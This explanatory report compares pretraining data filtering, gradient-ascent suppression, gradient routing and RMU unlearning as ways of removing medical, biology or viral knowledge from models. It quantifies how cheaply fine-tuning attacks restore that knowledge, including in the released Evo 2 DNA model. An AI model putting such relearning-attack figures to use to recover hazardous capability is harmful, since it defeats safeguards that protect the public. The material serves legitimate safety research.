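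Both studies measure recovery through the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token:

loss = average over tokens of −log P(token | preceding text)

A model that has lost medical knowledge has a higher loss on medical text than an untreated model of the same size. The researchers fine-tune the treated model on biomedical papers from PubMed and count the tokens it needs before its loss on other PubMed papers falls to the untreated model's level.

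### Filtering by document or by token

O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents from the biology corpus. This method is imprecise because medical text appears in documents on many subjects. A news story about growing vegetables indoors, for example, may contain one sentence on food poisoning. Only about 23% of the documents in Rathi and Radford's corpus had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, and only half the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves many medical passages in the corpus.

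Rathi and Radford compared it with two methods that work on individual tokens. In the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter before noon", the medical part is "insert the catheter". With *loss masking*, the model reads the whole sentence, but training ignores its errors on those three words, so it isn't trained to produce them. It can still use them to predict "before noon", and may learn a little about them that way. With *token removal*, a placeholder replaces each medical token and training ignores errors there too, so the model never reads those words.

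To filter tokens, a developer needs a label for every token, and labels depend on context. The word "virus" is medical in one document and about computer security in another. Rathi and Radford got their first labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They had a language model pick out about 600 medical features of Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated one. They then used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier that needs much less compute and uses the words both before and after a token.

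The best classifier disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text. This catches nearly all the medical tokens but also many harmless ones, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left. But aggressive filtering lowered general performance.

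### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on each version of the corpus. To compare the filters, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss on medical text:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

They read the second number off a line through the results of unfiltered models of several sizes. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and 7,000-fold with token filtering, meaning that the token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

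That figure is easier to grasp as a model size. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights *N* times the number of training tokens *D*, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that a developer with a fixed budget should increase both in step, and the usual rule is about 20 tokens per weight. Compute then grows with the square of model size:

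compute ∝ *N* × *D* = *N* × 20*N* ∝ *N*²

So a model that uses 7,000 times less compute is √7,000 ≈ 84 times smaller. On medical text, the token-filtered model with 1.8 billion weights was about as good as an unfiltered model with 22 million. The document-filtered model was about as good as one with 330 million:

1.8 billion / √7,000 ≈ 22 million

1.8 billion / √30 ≈ 330 million

A slowdown of this size can come from a fairly modest difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute^(−0.05), for example, using 7,000 times less compute would raise it by a factor of 7,000^0.05 ≈ 1.56. The slowdown also compares ways of training a model from scratch, so it doesn't measure how much compute it takes to undo the filter. An attacker starts with the finished model and can train it on the text that the developer left out.

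### What the filtered models could answer

The lower prediction quality showed up on two sets of medical exam questions, where models trained on filtered data scored close to guessing. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and had no effect on other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to chat and gave them ordinary health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Token filtering made correct answers up to 20 times rarer than in the unfiltered model, and relevant or coherent ones about three times rarer. Document filtering had a smaller effect. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model gave contaminated food and the bacterium responsible, while the model trained with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

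Filtering also gave less protection when it started later in training. In models with up to 521 million weights, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made loss masking about ten times less effective. Because the gap forms early, developers who keep their weights private could train a filtered model first and add the missing subject later for trusted customers, without pretraining again.

### Retraining and model size

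To test whether the removal would last, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on PubMed. For each model, they searched a range of learning rates and used the one that reached the untreated model's loss in the fewest steps. They also tested models treated with RMU, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's activations on the text to be forgotten.

In models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many. Yet before the attack, the RMU model had by far the highest loss on medical text, about three times that of the token-removal model. Most of that excess disappeared within a couple of training steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. This matches findings by Łucki and colleagues and others that RMU left most of the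 knowledge in the weights of larger models.

The figures also imply that token removal cost the attacker about nine times as much as document filtering:

13 / 1.5 ≈ 8.7

That is a real advantage, but far smaller than the compute slowdowns of 7,000 and 30 suggest, since those differ by a factor of more than 200. One model can have much less medical knowledge than another without being much slower to learn it.

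As the models grew, undoing each treatment took a smaller share of pretraining compute. That share fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over it widened with size. Rathi and Radford's claim that filtering gets *more* effective with scale is consistent with this because it refers to the slowdown, which grows as larger unfiltered models learn more medicine and pull further ahead of the filtered ones. Recovery takes a smaller share of compute, probably because larger models also learn more from each new example. The drop in relative recovery compute matters more than the growing slowdown to someone deciding whether to publish a large model's weights.

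The first trend may not last either. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from examples in its prompt. The models they tested were all much smaller than current frontier models.

### Recognising a subject without knowing it

A model without medical knowledge can still give confident and dangerous advice, so a developer may also want it to refuse medical questions. A model may need to know a subject to recognise questions about it. For example, models that have seen little toxic text are worse at identifying it.

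A linear probe on the filtered models' activations could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well as a probe on the unfiltered model, and the gap was smaller in larger models. Rathi and Radford then trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The token-removal model refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

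Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A toxic sentence is harder to spot because the model has seen its words many times in other contexts. Another of their tests supports this. In small models, token filtering made it considerably harder for a probe to tell neurology papers from papers on infectious disease, although the probe could still separate both from non-medical text. So the developer could train the model to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble making it refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer questions about another.

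### Training against the text that the filter removed

Filtering only withholds text. The model may still learn some medicine from what remains, and training gives it no signal about how to treat the subject. Glarou and Jaggi used some of the removed documents to provide one. Their method, DETER, runs ordinary pretraining on the filtered corpus and regularly interrupts it with a step of gradient ascent on medical text. Leaving out the optimizer's refinements, the two kinds of step are:

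ordinary step: *θ* ← *θ* − η × gradient of the loss on filtered text

suppression step: *θ* ← *θ* + *c* × η × gradient of the loss on medical text

Here *θ* stands for the weights and *η* for the learning rate. The first step makes ordinary text more probable, and the second makes medical text less probable. The number *c* sets how strong the suppression is.

Glarou and Jaggi ranked documents by how medical they seemed and removed the top 20% of the corpus. On a labelled test set, this caught 99% of the medical documents, but fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. For suppression, they used only the top 5%, because training the model against a harmless document would do more damage than leaving it out.

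From the start of training, one suppression step follows every 50 ordinary steps. The value of *c* is 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. At 20 tokens per weight and about 328,000 tokens per step, the largest model trains for about 63,000 ordinary steps and 1,260 suppression steps. The suppression steps add about 2% to the computation.

The two kinds of step share the weights but keep separate records of past gradients. Optimizers usually smooth their updates with a running average, and a single average would mix up two opposing aims. Suppose the average for one weight is +1 after many ordinary steps, and each new gradient counts for a tenth. If the suppression step supplies a gradient of −1, the new average is:

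0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

The suppression step would then move the weight in the same direction as ordinary training, and *c* would make that move several times larger. The numbers are invented. With separate records, the suppression step uses only the history of earlier suppression steps.

Using the AdamW optimizer, Glarou and Jaggi trained one model of 224 million weights with shared records and another with separate records. Shared records raised loss by 25.2 on medical papers and 54.1 on biology papers, while separate records raised it by 8.1 and 2.0. But nearly all the extra medical loss from shared records disappeared within the first few steps of an attack. The attack needed 2.5 times as many tokens against the model with shared records as against a filtered model, compared with 3.4 times for the model with separate records.

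Gradient ascent has a poor reputation as an unlearning method because it tends to damage a model's other abilities. Here, the ordinary training steps between suppression steps seem to repair most of that damage. Glarou and Jaggi tried six other objectives in a small model, such as pushing its predictions toward a uniform distribution or toward those of a weaker model. None gave a better balance between resistance and general performance.

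They also applied gradient ascent to a finished, filtered model with 521 million weights, using the same medical documents. Retraining that model took 1.06 times as many tokens as retraining a model that had only been filtered, compared with 13.5 times when suppression took place during pretraining. The finished model's treatment also included a term that kept its other predictions stable, so the two methods differed in more than timing. Still, the results strongly suggest that the timing of suppression, rather than the choice of loss, explains the gap.

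### The cost of retraining at four sizes

Glarou and Jaggi compared suppression with document filtering, token removal and RMU. As in the first study, they gave the attacker the learning rate that worked fastest against each model. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. The last column is calculated from 20 pretraining tokens per weight.

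| Model size | Document filtering | RMU on a filtered model | Token removal | Suppression | Suppression, share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 0.010% |

In the largest model, retraining took about 20 times as much compute with suppression as with filtering alone. Suppression also harmed biology performance less than RMU or token removal did, and it raised loss on general text by only 0.01 over the unfiltered model.

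RMU did better than document filtering here, though it did worse in Rathi and Radford's study. The results don't conflict, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, so an attacker had to undo the RMU and then teach the model the missing medicine. RMU added about 50,000 tokens to the attack, little more than one step of 40,960 tokens. Filtering alone withstood between two and three steps, and suppression withstood about 51.

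Suppression's advantage over filtering grew from threefold to twentyfold because the number of tokens needed to undo suppression rose more than fivefold between the smallest and largest models, while the number needed to undo filtering fell by about a quarter. Pretraining grew about ninefold over the same range. As a share of pretraining, the tokens needed to undo suppression did not rise, and those needed to undo filtering fell from about 0.006% to 0.0005%. Suppression mostly kept pace with model size, while the other methods fell behind. Even this trend is uncertain, because the largest model used a different suppression strength and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once.

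They also varied when suppression began. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, had tested interventions that start after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, and found that the best time depends on how the model is later used. Suppression was more resistant to retraining when it started late. In the model with 521 million weights, undoing suppression that started at 60% took 16 times as much retraining as undoing filtering, compared with 13.5 times for suppression throughout. But the late start also did more damage to biology, and its advantage was smaller than in the model half that size. Loss masking, by contrast, worked much better when it started early. A filter has to be in place before the model learns the subject, but Glarou and Jaggi suggest that gradient ascent may be more precise once the model has developed separate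 representations for medicine and neighbouring subjects.

### What a twentyfold gain is worth

For the developer, the method is cheap. It adds about 2% to the computation and a third to a half to the memory that the training state takes up, and needs no documents beyond those the filter has already set aside. For an attacker, twenty times very little is still little. The largest model trained on about 20.6 billion tokens, so undoing the suppression cost:

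2.09 million / (1.03 billion × 20) ≈ 0.01% of pretraining

If pretraining had cost a hypothetical $10 million, the attack would cost about $1,000, compared with about $50 against filtering alone. Neither sum would stop a determined attacker. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small in absolute terms and that every method they tested failed within them.

The share would probably be even smaller for a commercial model. Developers often train small models on far more tokens than the 20-token rule requires, because small models are cheaper to run. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per weight. If a 1.03-billion-weight model were trained at that ratio and 2.09 million tokens were still enough for the attacker, they would equal about 0.0001% of its pretraining. But the attacker might need more, since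 the longer run would include many more suppression steps and the attacker would have to match a better model.

A twentyfold increase matters more if suitable text is scarce, as O'Brien and colleagues expect it to be for truly hazardous subjects. The papers in their attack averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers and 2.09 million is about 335. But nobody has tested whether suppression would be equally effective for a truly hazardous subject.

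A defence that makes learning slower could also discourage casual misuse, or gain time when combined with other safeguards. But on these figures, it's far too weak to be the main reason for publishing a model's weights.

The suppressed model was twenty times slower to retrain than the filtered model, which is close to a control that had never seen the forget data. This is encouraging, because Lee and colleagues' UNDO at best matched such a control. Slow learning therefore needn't come from missing knowledge alone. Suppression may leave the model without medical knowledge, or it may leave some knowledge in the weights along with something that obstructs learning. Glarou and Jaggi don't establish which. Benign relearning would help to settle this, but their attacks all used PubMed text.

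### Does matching the loss restore the ability?

All these estimates of recovery effort treat equal loss on PubMed text as full recovery. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) left open whether lower loss always improves performance on useful tasks. Medical papers also contain stock phrases, statistics and the standard layout of an abstract, and a model can reduce its loss by learning these without learning what treats a blood clot.

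Results from the filtered models suggest that this happens. Before any attack, the largest filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, a gap small enough to close in two or three training steps. The gap on medical questions was six times larger.

Glarou and Jaggi measured that deficit as the extra loss on the correct answer to each question, rather than by accuracy, because models this small often score near chance whatever they have learned. The table shows the results for models with 521 million weights, the largest size for which they report the deficit at the point where each model matched the unfiltered model on PubMed. A deficit of zero would mean that the model assigned the correct answers the same probability as the unfiltered model did.

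| Treatment | Deficit on medical questions before the attack | Deficit once PubMed loss matched | PubMed tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 | 0.12 million |
| RMU on a filtered model | 5.35 | 1.63 | 0.16 million |
| Token removal | 2.64 | 2.34 | 0.18 million |
| Suppression | 5.33 | 2.32 | 1.58 million |

By the researchers' own definition of recovery, all four models had recovered. None of them had regained the medical ability of an unfiltered model. A deficit of 1.54 means that, on average, each token of a correct answer was about a fifth as probable as in the unfiltered model, and a deficit of 2.32 means about a tenth:

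e^(−1.54) ≈ 0.21

e^(−2.32) ≈ 0.10

The filtered model got slightly worse at medical questions while its loss on medical papers improved, so the token counts in both studies probably understate how many tokens it would take to restore useful knowledge. This mismatch between loss and question answering may also partly explain why O'Brien and colleagues, who tested their filtered models with questions, found them still behind after 305 million tokens.

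Some of the remaining deficit is unrelated to medicine. Fine-tuning on papers can make a model worse at answering questions of any kind, and the suppressed model's deficit on general questions grew from 0.28 to 0.71 during the attack. Glarou and Jaggi compared every attacked model with an unfiltered model without the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning that model on PubMed too might have worsened its answers and made the deficits look smaller.

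The results in the table favor suppression over plain filtering. By this point the suppressed model had been trained on 13 times as much medical text as the filtered one, yet it still did worse on medical questions. RMU had lost almost all its effect, and the model it was applied to did about as well as the filtered one.

The case for suppression over token removal is weaker. When both models had matched the unfiltered model on PubMed, their deficits on medical questions were nearly the same, although the suppressed model had needed nine times as many tokens to reach that point. Glarou and Jaggi then continued the attack on their two largest models to 0.08% of the pretraining token count, or 8 million and 16 million tokens. At the end, the suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than the filtered ones, but no worse than those trained with token removal, which had caught up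 sooner at the larger size. Suppression's large lead over token removal therefore applies to predicting medical papers in a short attack, and disappears when a longer attack is judged by medical questions. A developer could combine the two methods by running suppression steps on a corpus with the medical tokens already removed, but Glarou and Jaggi leave that experiment to future work.

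## Confining biology knowledge to removable parameters

Every filter misses some documents, and the model learns from them. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their corpus. If they had instead used the threshold that best balanced missed documents against false alarms, 15% of the medical documents would have stayed in. A developer who wants to miss fewer documents must discard more harmless text or pay for better labels, which are expensive for a whole pretraining corpus.

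Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Beyond Data Filtering* that hazardous text missed by filters becomes a bigger problem as models grow. They cite experiments in which it took about as many planted documents to change a large model's behaviour as a small one's. If hazardous text works the same way, larger models will need more accurate filters. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, therefore tested a method that keeps the unwanted text in training. It steers what the model learns from that text into a small set of weights, which the developer deletes before release.

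### Dividing the network

Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), is a version of gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Ordinary training calculates a gradient for every weight, which is how fast the error would change if that weight changed, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Gradient routing first multiplies the gradients by numbers that depend on the text, usually 1 to let a gradient through or 0 to block it. This lets the developer choose which part of the network learns from which text.

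Before training with SGTM, the developer reserves a few neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject, along with a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. The developer also sorts the corpus into text that is confidently about the subject, text that is confidently about something else, and unlabelled text. The program treats each group differently:

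| Text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Active, and learn from it | Active, but do not learn from it |
| Labelled as something else | Switched off | Active, and learn from it |
| Unlabelled | Active, and learn from it | Active, and learn from it |

Switching off the reserved weights for some of the harmless text trains the rest of the network to work without them. When training ends, the program sets the reserved weights to zero.

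The original gradient routing method blocks gradients at the activations, so they can't travel back through the blocked neurons to earlier layers. This disturbs the training of other weights and still lets the unwanted text change some weights outside the reserved part. SGTM calculates every gradient as usual, then discards the ones for weights that should not learn from the text.

### Why missed documents settle in the reserved part

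An unlabelled biology article can change any weight, but Shilov and colleagues argue that much of its content still ends up in the reserved part. Training on labelled articles has already made the reserved neurons respond to biology, so an unlabelled biology article activates them too, and they receive strong gradients.

The arithmetic is simplest for a weight that feeds directly into a prediction. Training changes that weight in proportion to the remaining error times the activity of its neuron. Suppose the error is 0.4, a reserved neuron has an activity of 2 and an ordinary neuron has an activity of 0.5:

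reserved weight: 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

ordinary weight: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

In this invented example, the reserved weight changes four times as much. It then contributes more to predictions about biology, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. Cloud and colleagues proposed this effect in 2024 and named it absorption.

To look for absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They then gave it new, unlabeled stories and measured the size of the gradients relative to the size of the weights. Spanish stories mainly affected the reserved weights, and affected them much more than English stories did. But the other weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they learn little from Spanish text that the labeling missed. The researchers suggest that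 a gradient's direction matters as well as its size, and leave the question to future work.

### Spanish stories with deliberate labelling errors

The stories came from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in English, which Claude 3 Haiku translated into Spanish. The largest model had 64 million weights. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons. They then moved a chosen share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group, as if a classifier had missed them. For comparison, they trained models on a filtered corpus that still contained the missed stories.

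Missing even a small share of the Spanish stories made the filtered model much better at predicting Spanish. The SGTM model's Spanish improved more slowly as the error rate rose, and it was worse than the filtered model's at every error rate above zero. With 1% of the Spanish stories missed, the SGTM model predicted Spanish almost as badly as a model trained on a perfectly filtered corpus. Its English was slightly worse, at about the level the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

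The researchers also varied how often the classifier mistook English for Spanish. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier caught all of it, and its advantage was especially large when the classifier caught 40% to 80%. The SGTM model's English was worse than the filtered model's at most settings.

To estimate how much the model had learned from missed text, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish. In one SGTM run, the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. The finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these two numbers leakage:

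965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

A filter has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. The whole corpus contained 718 million Spanish tokens, so a filter would have to miss no more than about 0.13% of them to do as well:

965,000 / 718,000,000 ≈ 0.13%

In the 64-million-weight model, leakage stayed below 2% even when the classifier missed 40% of the Spanish text. Smaller models, down to 8 million weights, had more leakage, which suggests that even larger models might separate a subject more cleanly.

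The leakage figures may be too favourable. Deleting weights can make some words extremely improbable, which raises the loss even if the model still has the underlying knowledge. The researchers corrected for this in their other tests by adjusting the score of each token in the vocabulary after training, but they did not do so when they measured leakage. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words, while biology shares much of its vocabulary with medicine.

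### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They labelled each article with its most probable topic according to Wikipedia's own classifier. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the corpus's 3.7 billion tokens. They added no labelling errors this time, because the classifier already mislabels some articles and articles on other subjects also contain some biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology.

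They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. To express the results as computation, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

compute penalty = 1 − compute the unfiltered model needs / compute of the full training run

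A penalty of 95% means the treated model did no better than an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the compute. A negative penalty means it did better than the fully trained unfiltered model.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% | 6% |

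SGTM removed more biology knowledge than the strict filter and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The weak filter preserved those subjects far better than SGTM but left more biology knowledge. At equal performance on the neighbouring subjects, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model, with partly trained versions included in the comparison. A second experiment, on articles about the military and warfare, gave similar results.

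The 6% penalty on general subjects (an appendix also gives it as 5%) compares SGTM with no treatment at all. A developer choosing between SGTM and the weak filter faces a larger difference, because the filtered model spent the freed training steps on other articles:

1.10 / 0.94 ≈ 1.17

On general subjects, the weak filter's advantage over SGTM was equivalent to about 17% more compute. The original version of gradient routing used compute much less efficiently. By the end of training, its losses on both biology and other subjects were about the same as those of a weakly filtered model a fifth of the way through.

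SGTM can also produce two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and one without the reserved weights for everyone else. With the standard settings, however, the complete model was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85% even before deletion. Looser settings that let biology text train more of the network reduced that penalty to 30%, but the penalty after deletion was then 88%, so the public model kept more biology than a weakly filtered one.

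### Retraining the Wikipedia models

The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights on an equal mix of biology and other articles until each model predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. They also attacked a copy of the unfiltered model that they had treated with RMU.

| Treatment | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
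| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Undoing SGTM took seven times as much retraining as undoing RMU, but no more than undoing strict filtering. The SGTM model was worse at biology than the strictly filtered one for the first 150 steps of retraining, which would matter only against an attacker who stopped early. SGTM's advantages over strict filtering are that it removes the subject more selectively and tolerates labelling errors.

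The SGTM model might also resist partly because it is slightly weaker and so learns more slowly. To check, Shilov and colleagues compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, which were no better than the SGTM model on general subjects. Against these, the SGTM model recovered in about as many steps as the weakly filtered model.

At first, though, the SGTM model relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered model, which the researchers take as a sign that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. Most of the knowledge was probably absent, since the model later relearned as slowly as one trained without the biology articles. Retraining on unrelated text, which distinguished filtering from circuit breaking in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, would test more directly whether the knowledge was absent.

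All these results are measurements of loss. The models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so the study does not show whether SGTM would remove the ability to answer hazardous questions. Shilov and colleagues also expect that an SGTM model, like a filtered one, could still use dangerous information in its prompt.

### Three very different costs for undoing a filter

Undoing a filter took 85–92 million tokens in the Wikipedia study and 0.10–0.13 million in Glarou and Jaggi's medical study. O'Brien and colleagues had still not fully undone theirs after 305 million. The studies differed in many ways at once:

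| | Wikipedia biology | Medicine | Biological threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 254 million | 113 million to 1.03 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Retraining text | Biology articles, mixed with others | Medical papers | Papers related to biological threats |
| Learning rate | Not reported | Fastest of several | 0.00002 |
| Tokens on the subject per step | About 260,000 | About 41,000 | Up to about 33,000 |
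| Measure of recovery | Loss on biology articles | Loss on medical papers | Accuracy on questions |
| Tokens needed to undo filtering | 85–92 million | 0.10–0.13 million | More than 305 million |

Model size can't explain the difference between the first two studies. One of the medical models had 224 million weights, close to the 254 million of the Wikipedia model, but undoing its filter took only 0.12 million tokens:

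85 million / 0.12 million ≈ 700

The larger medical models needed slightly fewer tokens. If that trend continued, the 6.9-billion-weight models should have been easier to retrain, not harder. But the largest medical models had only about a billion weights, so this extrapolation is uncertain.

Larger training steps don't explain the difference either. Each step in the Wikipedia study used about six times as many tokens on the subject, but the attack still took 325 steps, compared with about three.

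The learning rate affected how quickly an attack worked. Against each of Glarou and Jaggi's models, the rates just below and just above the fastest one took longer to reach the target or never reached it. The optimizer also mattered, as undoing the filter on their smallest model took 0.13 million tokens when they used the Muon optimizer for both pretraining and the attack, and 0.27 million when they used AdamW for both.

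O'Brien and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is 1/25 of the rate that worked best against the filtered medical models trained with AdamW. The low rate may have slowed their attack, but larger models often need lower rates, so the comparison doesn't prove it. Settling the question would require testing a range of learning rates on their own models.

Results also depend on whether a study measures loss or question accuracy. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models still answered medical questions poorly after their loss had recovered. The difference in measures may explain much of the gap between the medical study and the one on biological threats, but not the 700-fold gap between the medical and Wikipedia studies, since both measured loss.

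A likelier explanation for that gap is the text on which each study measured loss. The Wikipedia corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles:

0.037 × 3.7 billion ≈ 137 million

The unfiltered Wikipedia model had trained on the same kind of articles as those in the test. To catch up, the attacker needed about two thirds as much biology text as the whole corpus contained. The unfiltered medical model had trained on educational web pages, but the test used medical papers. Retraining on such papers could lower the attacked model's loss by teaching it how they are written, and the unfiltered model had no comparable training. This explanation fits the poor answers to medical questions, but it is a conjecture. One could test it by repeating the medical attack with web pages for both the retraining and the test.

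The breadth of the subject is a weaker explanation, because medicine and Wikipedia's biology are both broad subjects, yet relearning biology took hundreds of times as many tokens. Breadth may still matter, since patterns common to all medical writing may be quick to learn, while questions about biological threats depend on particular facts that appear in few documents. The closest thing to a controlled test is the comparison between the two Wikipedia filters. Removing three neighbouring subjects as well as biology raised the number of tokens needed for recovery by only 8%, from 85 to 92 million. But the attacker had to relearn the same subject in both cases, so the effect of breadth is still unknown.

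The treated models in a single study usually share a design, a corpus, a retraining text and a definition of recovery, so ranking the treatments is meaningful even when the token counts depend heavily on those choices. Filtering took more retraining to undo than RMU did in both the Wikipedia study and Rathi and Radford's medical study. But the ratio was about 6.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second, so even the relative amounts of retraining don't transfer reliably between studies.

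Comparing token counts across studies can reverse the ranking of two methods. In its own study, SGTM only equalled strict filtering, while suppression during pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi's method, withstood up to twenty times as much retraining as filtering did in theirs. But SGTM took 92 million tokens to undo and suppression took at most 2.09 million, which makes SGTM look 44 times as sturdy. Glarou and Jaggi leave a direct comparison of the two methods to future work.

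## Filtered models released to the public: Evo 2 and gpt-oss

The filtered models described so far were experiments. Evo 2, a DNA model, and gpt-oss, a language model from OpenAI, are filtered models that anyone can download and retrain. Outside researchers have fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers left out, and OpenAI attacked gpt-oss before releasing it. Neither group had an unfiltered version of the same model for comparison.

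### What Evo 2's developers left out

Evo 2 predicts the next letter of a genome, one of DNA's four, much as a language model predicts the next token of a text. The Arc Institute, a biology research institute, and its partners released the model's weights, code and training data in February 2025. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe versions with 7 billion and 40 billion weights, the larger trained on 9.3 trillion letters.

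Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The developers wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design or alter viruses that cause disease in people. They excluded far more than human viruses because, as The New York Times (2026) reports, they also considered the similar viruses that infect other species.

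Brixi and colleagues checked the result in two ways. They measured perplexity, which is the loss in a different form:

perplexity = e^loss

Evo 2's perplexity was high on eukaryotic viruses, meaning it predicted their sequences poorly. Perplexity is 1 for a model that always predicts the right DNA letter with certainty and 4 for a model that gives each of the four letters an equal chance. The developers also compared the probabilities Evo 2 gave to mutated proteins from human viruses with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins work, and found no correlation. They ran both checks on the model as released, so the results don't show how it would behave after retraining.

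### Fine-tuning on close and distant relatives

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, examined this by applying three tests, together called BioRiskEval, to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. The first measures the model's perplexity on genomes of viruses that infect humans. The second checks how well the model ranks mutations by their effects, as measured in 16 laboratory datasets. The third checks how well a probe can predict the lethality of influenza strains in mice from the model's activations.

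For the perplexity test, the researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on all but one species in a genus, once with papillomaviruses and once with herpesviruses. Within 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor, perplexity on the held-back species fell to the level of harmless DNA from Evo 2's training data. An attacker may therefore need sequences from only part of the excluded class, because viruses in the same genus share much of their sequence.

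This effect weakened quickly with evolutionary distance. When Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, 1,000 training steps lowered perplexity for the papillomaviruses by about 20%, but it remained higher than for the harmless DNA. For the herpesviruses, even 2,000 steps made no significant difference. In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in 66 genome models, which were much worse at classifying viruses from genera outside the classifier's training set.

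Fine-tuning on a wider range of human viruses also improved the ranking of mutations. Wei and colleagues measured this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. After 2,000 steps, or about 29 hours on one processor, the average rose from 0.034 to 0.164. That is close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model trained without a virus filter, but it is still low. Squaring the correlation gives a rough idea of how much of the variation in rank it accounts for:

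0.164² ≈ 0.027, or about 3%

Wei and colleagues themselves say that the correlations are modest and do not show that Evo 2 poses a real-world threat.

### What the probes found before fine-tuning

Wei and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Evo 2 as released, using 5,600 labelled examples, to predict the effects of mutations. The best probe reached a correlation of 0.159 on other mutations, almost as high as that of the fine-tuned model's own rankings. On influenza, a probe trained on 37 strains reached a correlation of 0.46 with measured lethality. Further fine-tuning of the model hardly improved either probe. Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter.

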